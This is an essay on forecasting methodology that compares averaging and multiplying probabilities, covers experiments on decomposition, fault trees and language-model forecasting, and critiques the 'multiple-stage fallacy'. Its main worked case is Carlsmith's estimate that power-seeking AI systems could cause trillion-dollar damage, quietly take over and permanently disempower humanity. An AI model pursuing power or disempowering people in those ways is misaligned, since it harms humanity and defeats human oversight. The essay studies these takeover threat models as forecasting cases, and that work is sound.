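When six cases are averaged, an error in one shifts the average by only a sixth of its size, and errors in opposite directions cancel. When six factors are multiplied, an error in any one changes the product by the same percentage. Errors in opposite directions still cancel to some extent, which is why the last figure is 52% and not much higher. If all six factors were 20% too high, the product would be about three times the right answer, whereas an average of six cases that were each 20% too high would be only 20% too high.

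The comparison is less one-sided in percentage points. If two factors of 50% each have a typical error of ten points, their product is 25%, with a typical error of about seven points. The error is smaller in points but has grown from a fifth of the estimate to more than a quarter. The Brier score depends on the error in points, so the smaller error would count as an improvement on that score. Someone who needs to know whether a catastrophic risk is 2% or 6% cares more about proportions. The table also doesn't show that chains are worse than direct estimates, since a product with a typical error of 52% would be much more accurate than a direct guess that is usually wrong by a factor of five.

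A chain like Carlsmith's follows only one path through the cases, so the second half of the formula above drops out. This removes the averaging that made errors cancel.

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested the averaging method in two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general-knowledge questions. They repeated the questionnaire to see how much each person's answers changed, and scored accuracy with a quadratic rule, the family that includes the Brier score. Conditioned assessments were more repeatable and more accurate than direct ones. The researchers attributed this to the calculation, which reduced random error and produced fewer extreme probabilities.

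Both effects should help calibration. Suppose a student's settled opinion is that each of 300 statements is 70% likely to be true, and 70% of them are true. If random error makes the student answer 50% for a hundred of them, 70% for another hundred and 90% for the rest, about 70 statements in each group will still be true. The student will look overconfident about the statements given 90%, although the opinion behind the answers was perfectly calibrated. According to Wright, Bolger and Rowe, a sizeable body of research attributes much, but not all, of people's apparent miscalibration to random error like this. Averaging over cases would bring more of the answers back towards 70%.

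Less extreme answers are an improvement only for people whose answers were too extreme to begin with. The method also needs at least three judgements per question instead of one, and other ways of using three judgements might work as well. If a student could give three independent direct estimates, each with a typical error of ten points, their average would have an error of about six points, which is better than the eight points for the election. In practice, people remember their earlier answers, so repeated guesses are not independent. Even so, conditioned assessment should be compared with the average of several direct estimates, because a single direct estimate is too easy to beat.

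### Tournaments and extra effort

Many forecasters learned to decompose questions from Tetlock and Gardner's account of superforecasters, which lists this among ten rules. The rules draw on several years of tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events for a programme sponsored by US intelligence. Some people in these tournaments forecast much better than others, and the good forecasters often decomposed questions. But superforecasters differ from other volunteers in many other ways, so the tournaments can't show that decomposition made them good.

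The tournaments did include randomised tests of training. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, reported that less than an hour of instruction improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years. But the course combined several kinds of advice, such as starting from how often similar events have happened and updating as news comes in, and the researchers left the question of which parts helped to future work. Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of the ten rules, one at a time or as a set. The improvement from training therefore doesn't show how much decomposition contributes.

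*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found almost no tests of multiplying probabilities along a chain. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised by how little research the previous 25 years had produced. Researchers had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group in only a few cases. The clearest successes came from forecasting series of figures such as monthly sales. Edmundson found in 1990 that people extended such a series more accurately if they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson found in 2005 that people did better when they estimated the effects of simultaneous special events one by one. As the post notes, splitting up a series like this is very different from multiplying the probabilities of events that may never happen.

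The review also cites Goodwin and Wright's warning that decomposition can make forecasts worse. The parts may be less familiar or harder to think about than the whole, and a long list of questions may tire people. For example, an expert on reactor accidents might have a reasonable sense of how often plants of a certain type have safety problems but no idea how often a particular valve sticks.

Extra effort may account for some of the benefit in the 1975 experiment, and the same problem affects almost all of this research. Someone who has to answer six questions about a risk will usually think about it longer than someone who has to answer one, and may look up more facts.

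Decomposition takes more effort than direct forecasting, and that extra effort could itself improve the estimates. This weakens the case for decomposition where the recomposed estimates were better, as in the 1996 experiments, and makes the results stronger evidence against it where they were not. In the 1988 experiment, every recomposed forecast rested on at least two judgements, while the direct forecast rested on one. Fatigue could make recomposed forecasts worse, but probably not by much with so few parts.

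A fair comparison would give both groups the same time and access to information. Those making direct estimates could spend the time reviewing past cases or considering why their first answer might be wrong.

### Forecasts by language models

Language models make some of these comparisons easier because a researcher can put the same question to a model hundreds of times. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 forecasting prompts with a plain request for a probability. It tested four models released in 2024 on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved after the models' training data ended. Three of the prompts asked for some form of decomposition. The table also includes a general instruction to reason step by step.

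| Instruction | Change in Brier score (positive is worse) | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 points |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 16.7 points |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 points |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 | 16.2 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | 17.2 points |

None of these changes was statistically significant in the main analysis. All four instructions moved the models' forecasts further from 50% without making them reliably more accurate. The business students' probabilities, by contrast, became less extreme, but their final figures were calculated with a formula, whereas the models made another judgement to reach theirs.

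The models had little forecasting skill for any wording to build on. Their average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, slightly better than the 0.25 that results from answering 50% to every question.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two models trained to reason at length before answering, and tested a more elaborate prompt written by superforecasters. The prompt asks the model to give odds for the target, think of two or three related statements, give new odds for the target supposing each statement is true, and then settle on a final figure. It worsened the Brier score by 0.023. The difference was significant in the main analysis, but not in a simpler one after correction for multiple comparisons.

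The request resembles conditioned assessment with half of the steps missing. The model never estimates how likely the related statements are, never considers the target if they are false, and combines the answers intuitively. In the election example, this would be like asking how likely defeat is after a recession, getting 60%, and never asking how likely it is without one. If most of the statements a model thinks of would make the target more likely, its final figure will tend to be too high. Forecasts made this way averaged 50%, while the models in that study averaged roughly 42% to 45% across all wordings. The request also calls for odds, the format that most of the students in 1988 handled worse, though that may not apply to language models.

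A more favourable result comes from the forecasting company FutureSearch. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a particular drug by the end of the year. For each of 500 randomly chosen questions, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions to help answer it. The model GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and another model, Gemini 3 Pro, used all this material to make the final forecast. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro also forecast the same 500 questions using only GPT-5's research on the main question.

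| Forecasts of the 500 questions | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sub-questions | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| With sub-questions | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.132 |

The improvement came entirely from calibration. Calibration error fell by 0.018, while resolution, which the paper calls refinement, got slightly worse.

The gain from sub-questions may be partly luck. Bosse and colleagues describe it as significant, but when they randomly resampled the questions 10,000 times, the forecasts with sub-questions did better 94.4% of the time, just short of the 95% that researchers usually require even for a one-sided test. The calibration figures also vary considerably between samples. Without sub-questions, Gemini 3 Pro had a calibration error of 0.013 on the full set of questions, half its error on the 500-question sample.

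The comparison also mixes decomposition with extra work. The researchers present it as a test of whether more effort helps on their questions. The forecasts with sub-questions used several additional rounds of research, and GPT-5 did most of that research two days after its research on the main questions. Two days of news can matter for events that resolve within weeks. To isolate the effect of decomposition, the researchers would have needed a third set of forecasts, with the same amount of extra research on the main question as a whole, done on the same days.

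Gemini 3 Pro read the sub-forecasts alongside the other evidence and was free to ignore them. Nobody multiplied them together. A sub-question could help without being a factor in a chain of probabilities, for example by revealing a missed deadline that settled the main question. The experiment therefore gives some support to breaking a question down to gather evidence before estimating the answer directly, but it did not test whether multiplying the sub-forecasts would have produced a good forecast.

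The forum post proposes a direct test of multiplication. Four forecasters would spend twenty minutes on each question, deciding at random whether to decompose it, and would make 70 forecasts in under six hours. Giving both methods equal time would fix the main problem with the FutureSearch comparison, but the test would be far too small. If individual Brier scores varied as much as they did there, 35 forecasts of each kind could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.1 or more, roughly ten times the 0.009 gain FutureSearch found. Detecting a gain that small would take something like 1,500 questions, each answered both ways. A person who has decomposed a question can't forget the parts before estimating the answer directly, but a language model can answer the second time with no memory of the first, so an experiment of that size is already practical for models.

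## Choosing the factors

The factors a forecaster chooses can change the probability estimate. A single chain of events covers only one route to the catastrophe, so multiplying the probabilities along it tends to give an estimate that is too low. Listing several routes tends to make the estimate too high, because people judge an event more likely once they see several ways it could happen.

### From one route to several

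Suppose a laboratory stores a dangerous virus, and an analyst wants the probability that it escapes within 30 years. The analyst starts with one route, in which a worker catches the virus (20%), nobody notices the infection (50%), and the worker goes home while infectious (40%). If those figures are right, the probability of an escape is at least their product, 4%, because the virus escapes whenever all three happen. It is probably higher, since the virus could also get out through the waste or the air.

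The 4% is a lower bound only if the factors are right. If the correct chance of a worker catching the virus were 5%, this route's probability would be 1%, and the total risk might well be below 4%.

How far the total exceeds the product depends on how much of the risk runs through the listed route. Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives

P(catastrophe) = P(listed route) / P(listed route | catastrophe)

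The product of the factors equals the total probability only when the catastrophe can't happen any other way. If 80% of the probability of an escape came from infected workers, and the product for that route were 4%, the total would be 4% / 0.8 = 5%. If only half came from infected workers, the total would be 8%.

To include the other routes, the analyst estimates a chain for each and then works out how often they coincide.

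| Event within 30 years | Probability |
|---|---|
| A: an infected worker carries the virus out | 4% |
| B: the virus escapes in untreated waste | 3% |
| C: the virus escapes through a faulty air filter | 2% |
| A and B | 0.5% |
| A and C | 0.4% |
| B and C | 0.3% |
| A, B and C | 0.1% |

Adding the three routes gives 9%, which is too high because it counts some cases more than once. The correct formula is

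P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

This gives 9% − 1.2% + 0.1% = 7.9%. The last term adds back cases with all three escapes, which the first three terms count three times and the next three subtract three times.

An easier method is to put the routes in order and count each one only when the virus has not escaped by an earlier one. Infected workers contribute the full 4%, waste contributes 3% − 0.5% = 2.5%, and the air filter contributes the 1.4% of cases in which it is the only route. The total is again 7.9%. In practice, the analyst would estimate how likely the virus is to escape in the waste if no worker carries it out, then multiply that by 96%, the chance that no worker does.

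If the analyst knows nothing about the overlaps, the total could be anywhere from 4%, the probability of the most likely route, to 9%, the sum of all three. Treating the routes as independent gives 8.7%. That is a little too high here, because a badly run laboratory is likely to fail in several ways at once. Overlaps matter much more when the routes are probable. Three routes of 40% each add up to an impossible 120%, but if they are independent the total is 78%.

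Engineers organise such routes in a fault tree, a diagram with the failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. The engineering version of a route is a minimal cut set, which lecture slides from the University of Nottingham define as a smallest list of component failures that is enough to make the system fail. In one example, the system fails if components B and D both fail, or if A, B and C all fail. The slides show this system as two different trees. An engineer who calculates the probability of failure will get the same answer from either tree, but people who judge the probabilities by looking at a tree are sensitive to how it is drawn.

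### How lists raise estimates

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. One group of participants imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and said how many belonged under each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

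Suppose people with the full tree put 35 cases under those three branches and 5 under "all other problems". People with the shorter tree should then put 40 under "all other problems", because the missing causes still stop cars from starting. In the experiment, experienced garage mechanics increased that category by only about half as much as they should have, and people without their experience did worse. Splitting one branch into two also made people think it was more important, though adding detail within branches made little difference.

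Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the underestimate. People may not think of causes the tree leaves out, they may be unsure what "all other problems" includes, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The same could be true of people reading a published risk estimate.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. A person compares the support for a hypothesis H, roughly the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind, with the support for its alternative A:

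judged P(H) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose a catastrophe has a support of 4 and its absence a support of 16, so its judged probability is 4/20, or 20%. If someone then describes the catastrophe as three specific routes, with supports of 3, 2 and 2, its total support rises to 7 and its judged probability to 7/23, or 30%, even though the evidence hasn't changed. If someone instead lists ways to avoid the catastrophe, and this raises the support for its absence from 16 to 24, the judged probability falls to 4/28, or 14%, again with no new evidence.

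*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which they gave an average of 50%. The others saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

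The longer list may have improved those estimates by reminding doctors of illnesses they had overlooked. That can't explain the next experiment, in which 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, but the averages add up to 164%. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

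Asking about an outcome doesn't always raise its estimate. Among 149 medical students who read about the same patient, those who estimated his chance of surviving the hospital stay averaged 78%, and those who estimated his chance of dying averaged 21%, for a total of 99%. The excess appears when people judge one specific possibility against several others that nobody has spelled out. A forecaster who estimates the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI one at a time, each against the vague alternative that it doesn't happen, is in much the same position as the physicians in Tel Aviv. Adding the three estimates would carry any excess into the total.

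Philip Tetlock found a related problem among political experts in the research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The best forecasters in his study were open-minded and questioned their own views. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, that habit also made them prone to give alternative outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Scenario exercises, in which experts imagine how different futures might come about, can lead to this mistake because an open-minded expert can find a plausible story for almost any future. Organisers of later forecasting tournaments taught people to imagine more futures but warned them not to let the probabilities of a complete set of alternatives add up to more than 100%.

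The effect reverses when each route is listed with its own small probability. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a new infection from flea bites. The participants then rated how likely infection seemed on an unmarked slider that ran from 0 to 100. The average rating was 56 among those who read about a single kind of flea, 61 among those who saw a list of seven kinds, and 48 among those who saw the same list with a probability for each kind, such as 8%. In another experiment, adding a second cause with a probability of 0.001% made a medicine's side effect seem less likely.

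These participants already knew the total and were reporting how likely it felt, so the result is weak evidence about how experts estimate unknown probabilities. It matters more for readers of a finished estimate, because a table of ten routes at 2% each might reassure them about a total risk of nearly 20%.

### One person, several answers

An expert might directly estimate the probability of some catastrophe at 10%. If asked to break it into a chain of six factors, the expert might give each 60%, for a product of 4.7%. If asked instead for five mutually exclusive routes to the catastrophe, the expert might give each 4%, for a total of 20%. The three estimates differ even though every answer seems moderate and the expert has learned nothing new.

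The evidence that lists push estimates up is much better than the evidence that chains push them down, because it includes experiments on experts. The argument about chains is mostly arithmetic. Six factors of 80% multiply to 26%, and people who dislike giving probabilities close to 100% will get low products from long chains, a problem that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. But in the experiments on quantities, decomposition raised the answers to most problems. People, including physicians, also tend to judge a combination of events more likely than their own estimates of the separate events allow, so some of the drop from a direct estimate to a product may correct an error.

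### Whether catastrophe or safety is the chain

Carlsmith's estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* requires six statements to be true for the catastrophe to happen, so it is avoided if any one of them is false. Some critics think the reverse is true, that avoiding catastrophe requires several things to go right and a single failure is enough to cause it.

Nate Soares, then head of the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). As an illustration, he supposed that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to sound reasonable might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them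 gives a 22.5% chance of survival and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers. He worried that Carlsmith's figure was low mainly because Carlsmith had chosen to list many conditions for catastrophe rather than for survival.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought forecasters should ask how humanity could reach a position in which nobody will deploy an AI system that takes over, much as board game players often plan for positions from which they would be confident of winning. He argued that Carlsmith's questions encourage people to imagine one dangerous system and forget how many developers there might be. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that takes over, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

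Carlsmith replied that few routes to this kind of catastrophe avoid his factors. Almost any story in which AI systems seize power involves enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity, and most of the main ones involve strong incentives and a difficult safety problem. The exceptions he found most plausible were cases where people build dangerous systems without much incentive, or where safety is easy and they fail at it anyway. He doubted that these made up more than about half of the risk.

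All three men gave figures for the six factors, so it is possible to check how much of their disagreement comes from missing routes.

| Factor, given those above it | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 75% | 90% |
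| Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **30%** | **69%** |

Lifland put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route at about 35% to 40%, so at least three-quarters of his total comes from the routes covered by Carlsmith's six factors. If routes outside the six factors made up half of Carlsmith's total risk, his estimate would only double to about 10%. Those routes would have to make up 85% of the total to raise his estimate from 5.1% to 35% without changing any factor. The critics' estimates support Carlsmith's reply about coverage, and most of the gap between their estimates and his comes from the values of the factors, especially the third and fifth.

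But Soares also claimed that the structure leads people to choose low values, which the reply about missing routes doesn't address. The table shows that using six factors doesn't force anyone to a low answer, though Soares and Lifland were both aware of the problem. Soares also tried a version with three factors and got 77% instead of 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully allowed for the effect he was warning about. But these were quick guesses, and the six-factor version requires more specific things to happen, so some of the difference may be justified.

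Carlsmith had also restated his premises in positive terms, as reasons the catastrophe would not happen. Soares pointed out that this doesn't test his objection, because it is the same structure negated, with any one of the reasons enough for safety.

The survival chain is also incomplete. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, for instance if researchers had fewer than 20 years but the problem was easy. The 22.5% is therefore a lower bound on the probability of survival, just as the 5.1% is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. If both sets of figures were right, the probability of catastrophe could be anything from 5.1% to 77.5%. To narrow this range, forecasters would have to estimate the probability that humanity survives when at least one condition fails. Most of the disagreement is about this number, which neither chain includes.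 If it is 40%, total survival is 22.5% + 0.775 × 40% = 53.5%, and the risk is 46.5%. If it is 90%, the risk is below 8%.

Lifland's point about the number of developers is a fair criticism of how people read the questions. Carlsmith's fourth factor covers damage by deployed systems in general, so a careful forecaster should already count every developer, but the wording doesn't prompt anyone to do so. The 64% in the example holds only if the developers' failures are independent and one failure is enough. Developers who share a reliable safety method would tend to succeed together, and safe systems might help contain a dangerous one.

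Researchers could test the effect of structure by randomly assigning experts to estimate either a chain of events leading to catastrophe or one leading to safety. Both groups would also estimate what happens if their chain breaks, so their totals for the risk of catastrophe should agree. If the catastrophe group's totals were consistently lower, the structure would be influencing how experts estimate the factors. Until someone runs this test, a forecaster can do both exercises and try to reconcile the results.

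### How many factors to use

In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith suggested that factors should be claims that people can doubt for largely separate reasons. He thought three was close to the minimum for his argument: advanced AI arrives by 2070, making it safe is a real problem, and humanity fails to solve it and dies as a result.

It also helps to ask whether many cases would stop at a given stage. Carlsmith thinks many would stop between his fourth and fifth factors, since he gives a 60% chance that systems which have already done $1 trillion of damage never permanently disempower humanity. Soares thinks few systems would be capable of that much damage without also being capable of killing everyone, so for him the two factors are nearly one event and he would lose little by merging them. A forecaster who is unsure can estimate the merged factor directly. Carlsmith's figures imply 65%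 × 40% = 26% for both, and if that seems clearly wrong as an answer to the merged question, the forecaster should reconsider at least one of the figures.

Some factors need splitting because they contain more than one claim. Carlsmith's third factor combines the claim that safe systems are much harder to build with the claim that dangerous ones look attractive enough to deploy. Someone could accept the first claim but expect developers to notice the danger, and a single percentage wouldn't show which claim they doubted.

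Splitting should stop when the new factors are no easier to estimate than the one they replace, a condition MacGregor and Armstrong found so important for quantities. Splitting a factor is also a waste of effort when it has little effect on the final estimate. Removing Carlsmith's last factor, at 95%, would raise his estimate only from 5.1% to 5.4%, whereas using Lifland's figure for the fifth factor would double the estimate.

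### Defining the factors

A factor needs a definition clear enough that people can later agree on whether it came true. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form that Carlsmith's reviewers filled in, asked for rough probabilities of "imprecisely operationalized claims", on the grounds that even a rough number is better than a word like "plausible". This is reasonable for a first discussion, but two reviewers may give different numbers because they are picturing different events. Soares, for example, replaced Carlsmith's definition of dangerous AI systems with a broader concept of his own, and acknowledged that this might explain some of their disagreement. The numbers in his column of the table are therefore not strictly answers to the same questions.

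Carlsmith's $1 trillion threshold is more precise than most, but people could still disagree about whether it had been met. A usable definition would specify which year's dollars to use, the period over which to add up the damage, who measures it, and whether to include damage from a war in which people ordered AI systems to attack. It would also have to cover a quiet takeover, in which people gradually hand over authority and nothing is visibly destroyed until it is too late. One way to test a definition is to write several short imaginary histories of the next few decades and ask two people to decide separately whether the factor came true in each.

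The third factor is harder to repair, because it compares the difficulty of building two kinds of system, and perhaps nobody will ever measure that. A forecaster could replace it with something observable, such as whether most leading developers' systems pass an agreed safety test by 2040. But a system might pass the test and still be dangerous, so the forecaster would need another factor for the chance of that.

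### Leaving room for unlisted routes

However carefully someone chooses the factors, the estimate needs a separate line for routes that nobody listed. A forecaster can fill it in by supposing that the catastrophe has happened and estimating how likely it is that all the listed factors were true. If Carlsmith's answer were 80%, his total would be 5.1% / 0.8, or about 6.4%. That increase of about 1.3 percentage points is consistent with the point or two he said he would add.

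The experiments suggest that people make this remainder too small. If the forecaster allowed for only half of what was missing, as the mechanics did, the correct share for unlisted routes would be 40% instead of 20%, and the total would be 8.5%. A result about cars that won't start is a weak basis for an exact correction but a good reason to look harder for missing routes. The forecaster could ask people who haven't seen the list to write their own, then add any new routes in order, counting overlaps only once.

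Listing only routes to catastrophe would again push estimates upward. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail and spelling out the alternatives to the one being judged. For a catastrophe, this means giving equal attention to the ways it might not happen, such as a successful warning or a system that breaks down before doing much harm.

In fields with a long record of accidents, analysts can also check how often engineers' models left out the cause, and use that share as a guide to the remainder, the probability assigned to causes not on the list. An unprecedented catastrophe has no such record, so the remainder is a guess. It should have its own line in the table so that readers can replace it with their own estimate.

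## Estimating each factor given the ones before it

A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each factor, assuming all the earlier ones have come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people do this so badly that they should give up the method. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists several stages an outcome has to pass through, gives each a reasonable-looking probability, multiplies them, and gets a small number for something that may well happen. His best-known example comes from US politics.

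### Six stages to a nomination

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages Silver thought Trump would have to survive: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprints Silver's explanation of his arithmetic. He assumed a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which gives about a 1.6% chance of surviving all six.

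Trump won the nomination, but one outcome proves little about a forecast. As the Wharton professor Barbara Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton, "It's very hard to show that a forecast is wrong." MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver's later view that 2% or 5% had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Someone who said 12.5% would still have expected Trump to lose seven times out of eight. The nomination favours 12.5% over 2% by about six to one, which is stronger evidence than most single events provide. But people remember this forecast because it failed. If Silver had given 2% to fifty outsiders over the years, he should have expected one of them to win, and people would write about that one rather than the 49 who lost.

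According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver criticised experts during the previous campaign for dismissing another outsider, Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. Silver thought he had "over-learned" from this single case when Trump ran. He also admitted that his early figures for Trump were educated guesses made without a statistical model.

Yudkowsky's case rests more on what Silver's figures implied during the race than on the final outcome. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. Silver's figures of 50% for each of the two remaining stages implied a 25% chance. Arbital suggests that the market price implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention after that.

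This comparison is also imperfect, because Silver's last two factors had to cover every way Trump might have got that far, including narrow escapes, whereas traders in March could see the polls, the delegate counts and the surviving opponents. But Silver's own later forecasts point in the same direction. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes them as 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. No state had voted by early January, so Trump could have passed at most two of the six stages. Four more at 50% each would have given him 6%, about half of Silver's forecast at the time. Some of the increase may reflect new polls, but some of it probably reflects what Silver had learned about the later stages from Trump's survival, which a forecaster who conditions properly would have taken into account in advance.

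### Three separate mistakes

The name "multiple-stage fallacy" covers three mistakes, and a forecaster can make any one of them without the others.

Incomplete conditioning has a crude form, in which the forecaster simply multiplies unconditional probabilities, as in the earlier example of a plant's two safeguards. Silver knew better than that. Yudkowsky suspects a subtler problem, which is that people who imagine a surprising event change their minds much less than they would if they saw it happen. Take Carlsmith's fifth factor, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. A forecaster who expects people to keep AI systems under control has to estimate it for a world where such systems have already sought power and done over $1 trillion of damage. In that world the forecaster was wrong about something important, and the same error may well affect whether anyone can stop the systems. Someone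 who keeps all their present beliefs and merely adds the damage to them will answer too low. (If one hidden cause drives all the factors, the conditional probabilities should rise along the chain.)

Another mistake is to avoid probabilities close to 1. The table shows the product when every factor has the same value.

| Value of each factor | 3 factors | 6 factors | 12 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
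| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 85% | 61% | 38% | 14% |

Suppose the right figure for each of six factors is 95%, so that the outcome has a 74% chance. A forecaster who is afraid of sounding overconfident might say 85% each time and get 38%. Each answer is off by only ten points, but the outcome goes from likely to unlikely. Six equal factors must each be 98.3% for their product to reach 90%, and 24 factors must each be 99.6%. According to Arbital's article, people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this error because they have learned to distrust such high figures.

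*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) mentions the same difficulty in safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. High confidence in the overall claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it.

Avoiding extremes can also push the product up. Suppose the correct values of two factors are 95% and 1%, so their product is just under 1%. A forecaster who moves them to 85% and 5% gets more than 4%. The habit leads to underestimates when most factors are nearly certain and to overestimates when one is very unlikely. Many estimates of catastrophic risk contain at least one factor that the forecaster considers unlikely, so the direction of the error isn't obvious in advance.

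The remaining mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid any fight at the convention. A forecaster can correct this mistake by including the other routes to the outcome. The other two mistakes, failing to condition properly on earlier stages and avoiding extreme probabilities, affect the factor estimates themselves. Arbital also warns that a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to list more stages.

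### Replies to the criticism

Yudkowsky used a blog post by Jeff Kaufman as another example of the fallacy and called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that an organisation would preserve his body after death and someone would later revive him. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his factors were already conditional. For instance, two of them were that society might collapse and that his cryonics organisation might go out of business. Because these are related, he had estimated the chance of the second assuming that society survived. He had also thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

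Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that it is "really hard" to imagine several surprising events and absorb what they would imply, and thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. His first version also had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. But he denied looking for a low answer. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had set a threshold for signing up before he built the model.

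A more recent dispute shows why conditional wording may not be enough. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligent AI, and listed five ways humanity might avoid the catastrophe they predict.

| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
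| Ordinary training is enough to make them safe | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated safety methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see a near miss and shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but said he had avoided it by assuming at each stage that the earlier protections had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply all the probabilities an argument needs. Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful but replied that people can tell themselves they are conditioning without doing it. He accused the blogger of all three mistakes. He said the list omitted routes such as a gradual loss of human control. The blogger had also defended some of his figures by taking "the outside view on each step",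 which to Harms meant choosing moderate numbers without imagining the specific world each step describes. To illustrate the problem, Harms supposed that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, given that it survived the year before. Each figure sounds optimistic, but together they give a 63% chance of extinction.

The estimate in the third row of the table may not fully account for the rows before it. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem is probably harder than the blogger expected, and his confidence in other methods should fall too. If he lowered that confidence from 70% to 40% and, for similar reasons, lowered the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 30%, the total would rise from 2.6% to 9.1%. But the failure might instead frighten developers into trying much harder, which would raise both figures. The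 forecaster still has to work out which effect is larger, even with "given the above" written in front of each question.

None of these arguments shows how often people make the mistake in practice. Kaufman counted two examples in Yudkowsky's original post: Silver's election forecast and Kaufman's own cryonics estimate. Nobody will know for a long time whether cryonics works, so the only evidence from outcomes was one election. Nobody seems to have compared a large set of multi-stage forecasts with what happened and found that they were too low on average. The 1988 experiment by Wright, Saunders and Ayton is a weak test of long chains because its recomposed forecasts combined only a few judgements.

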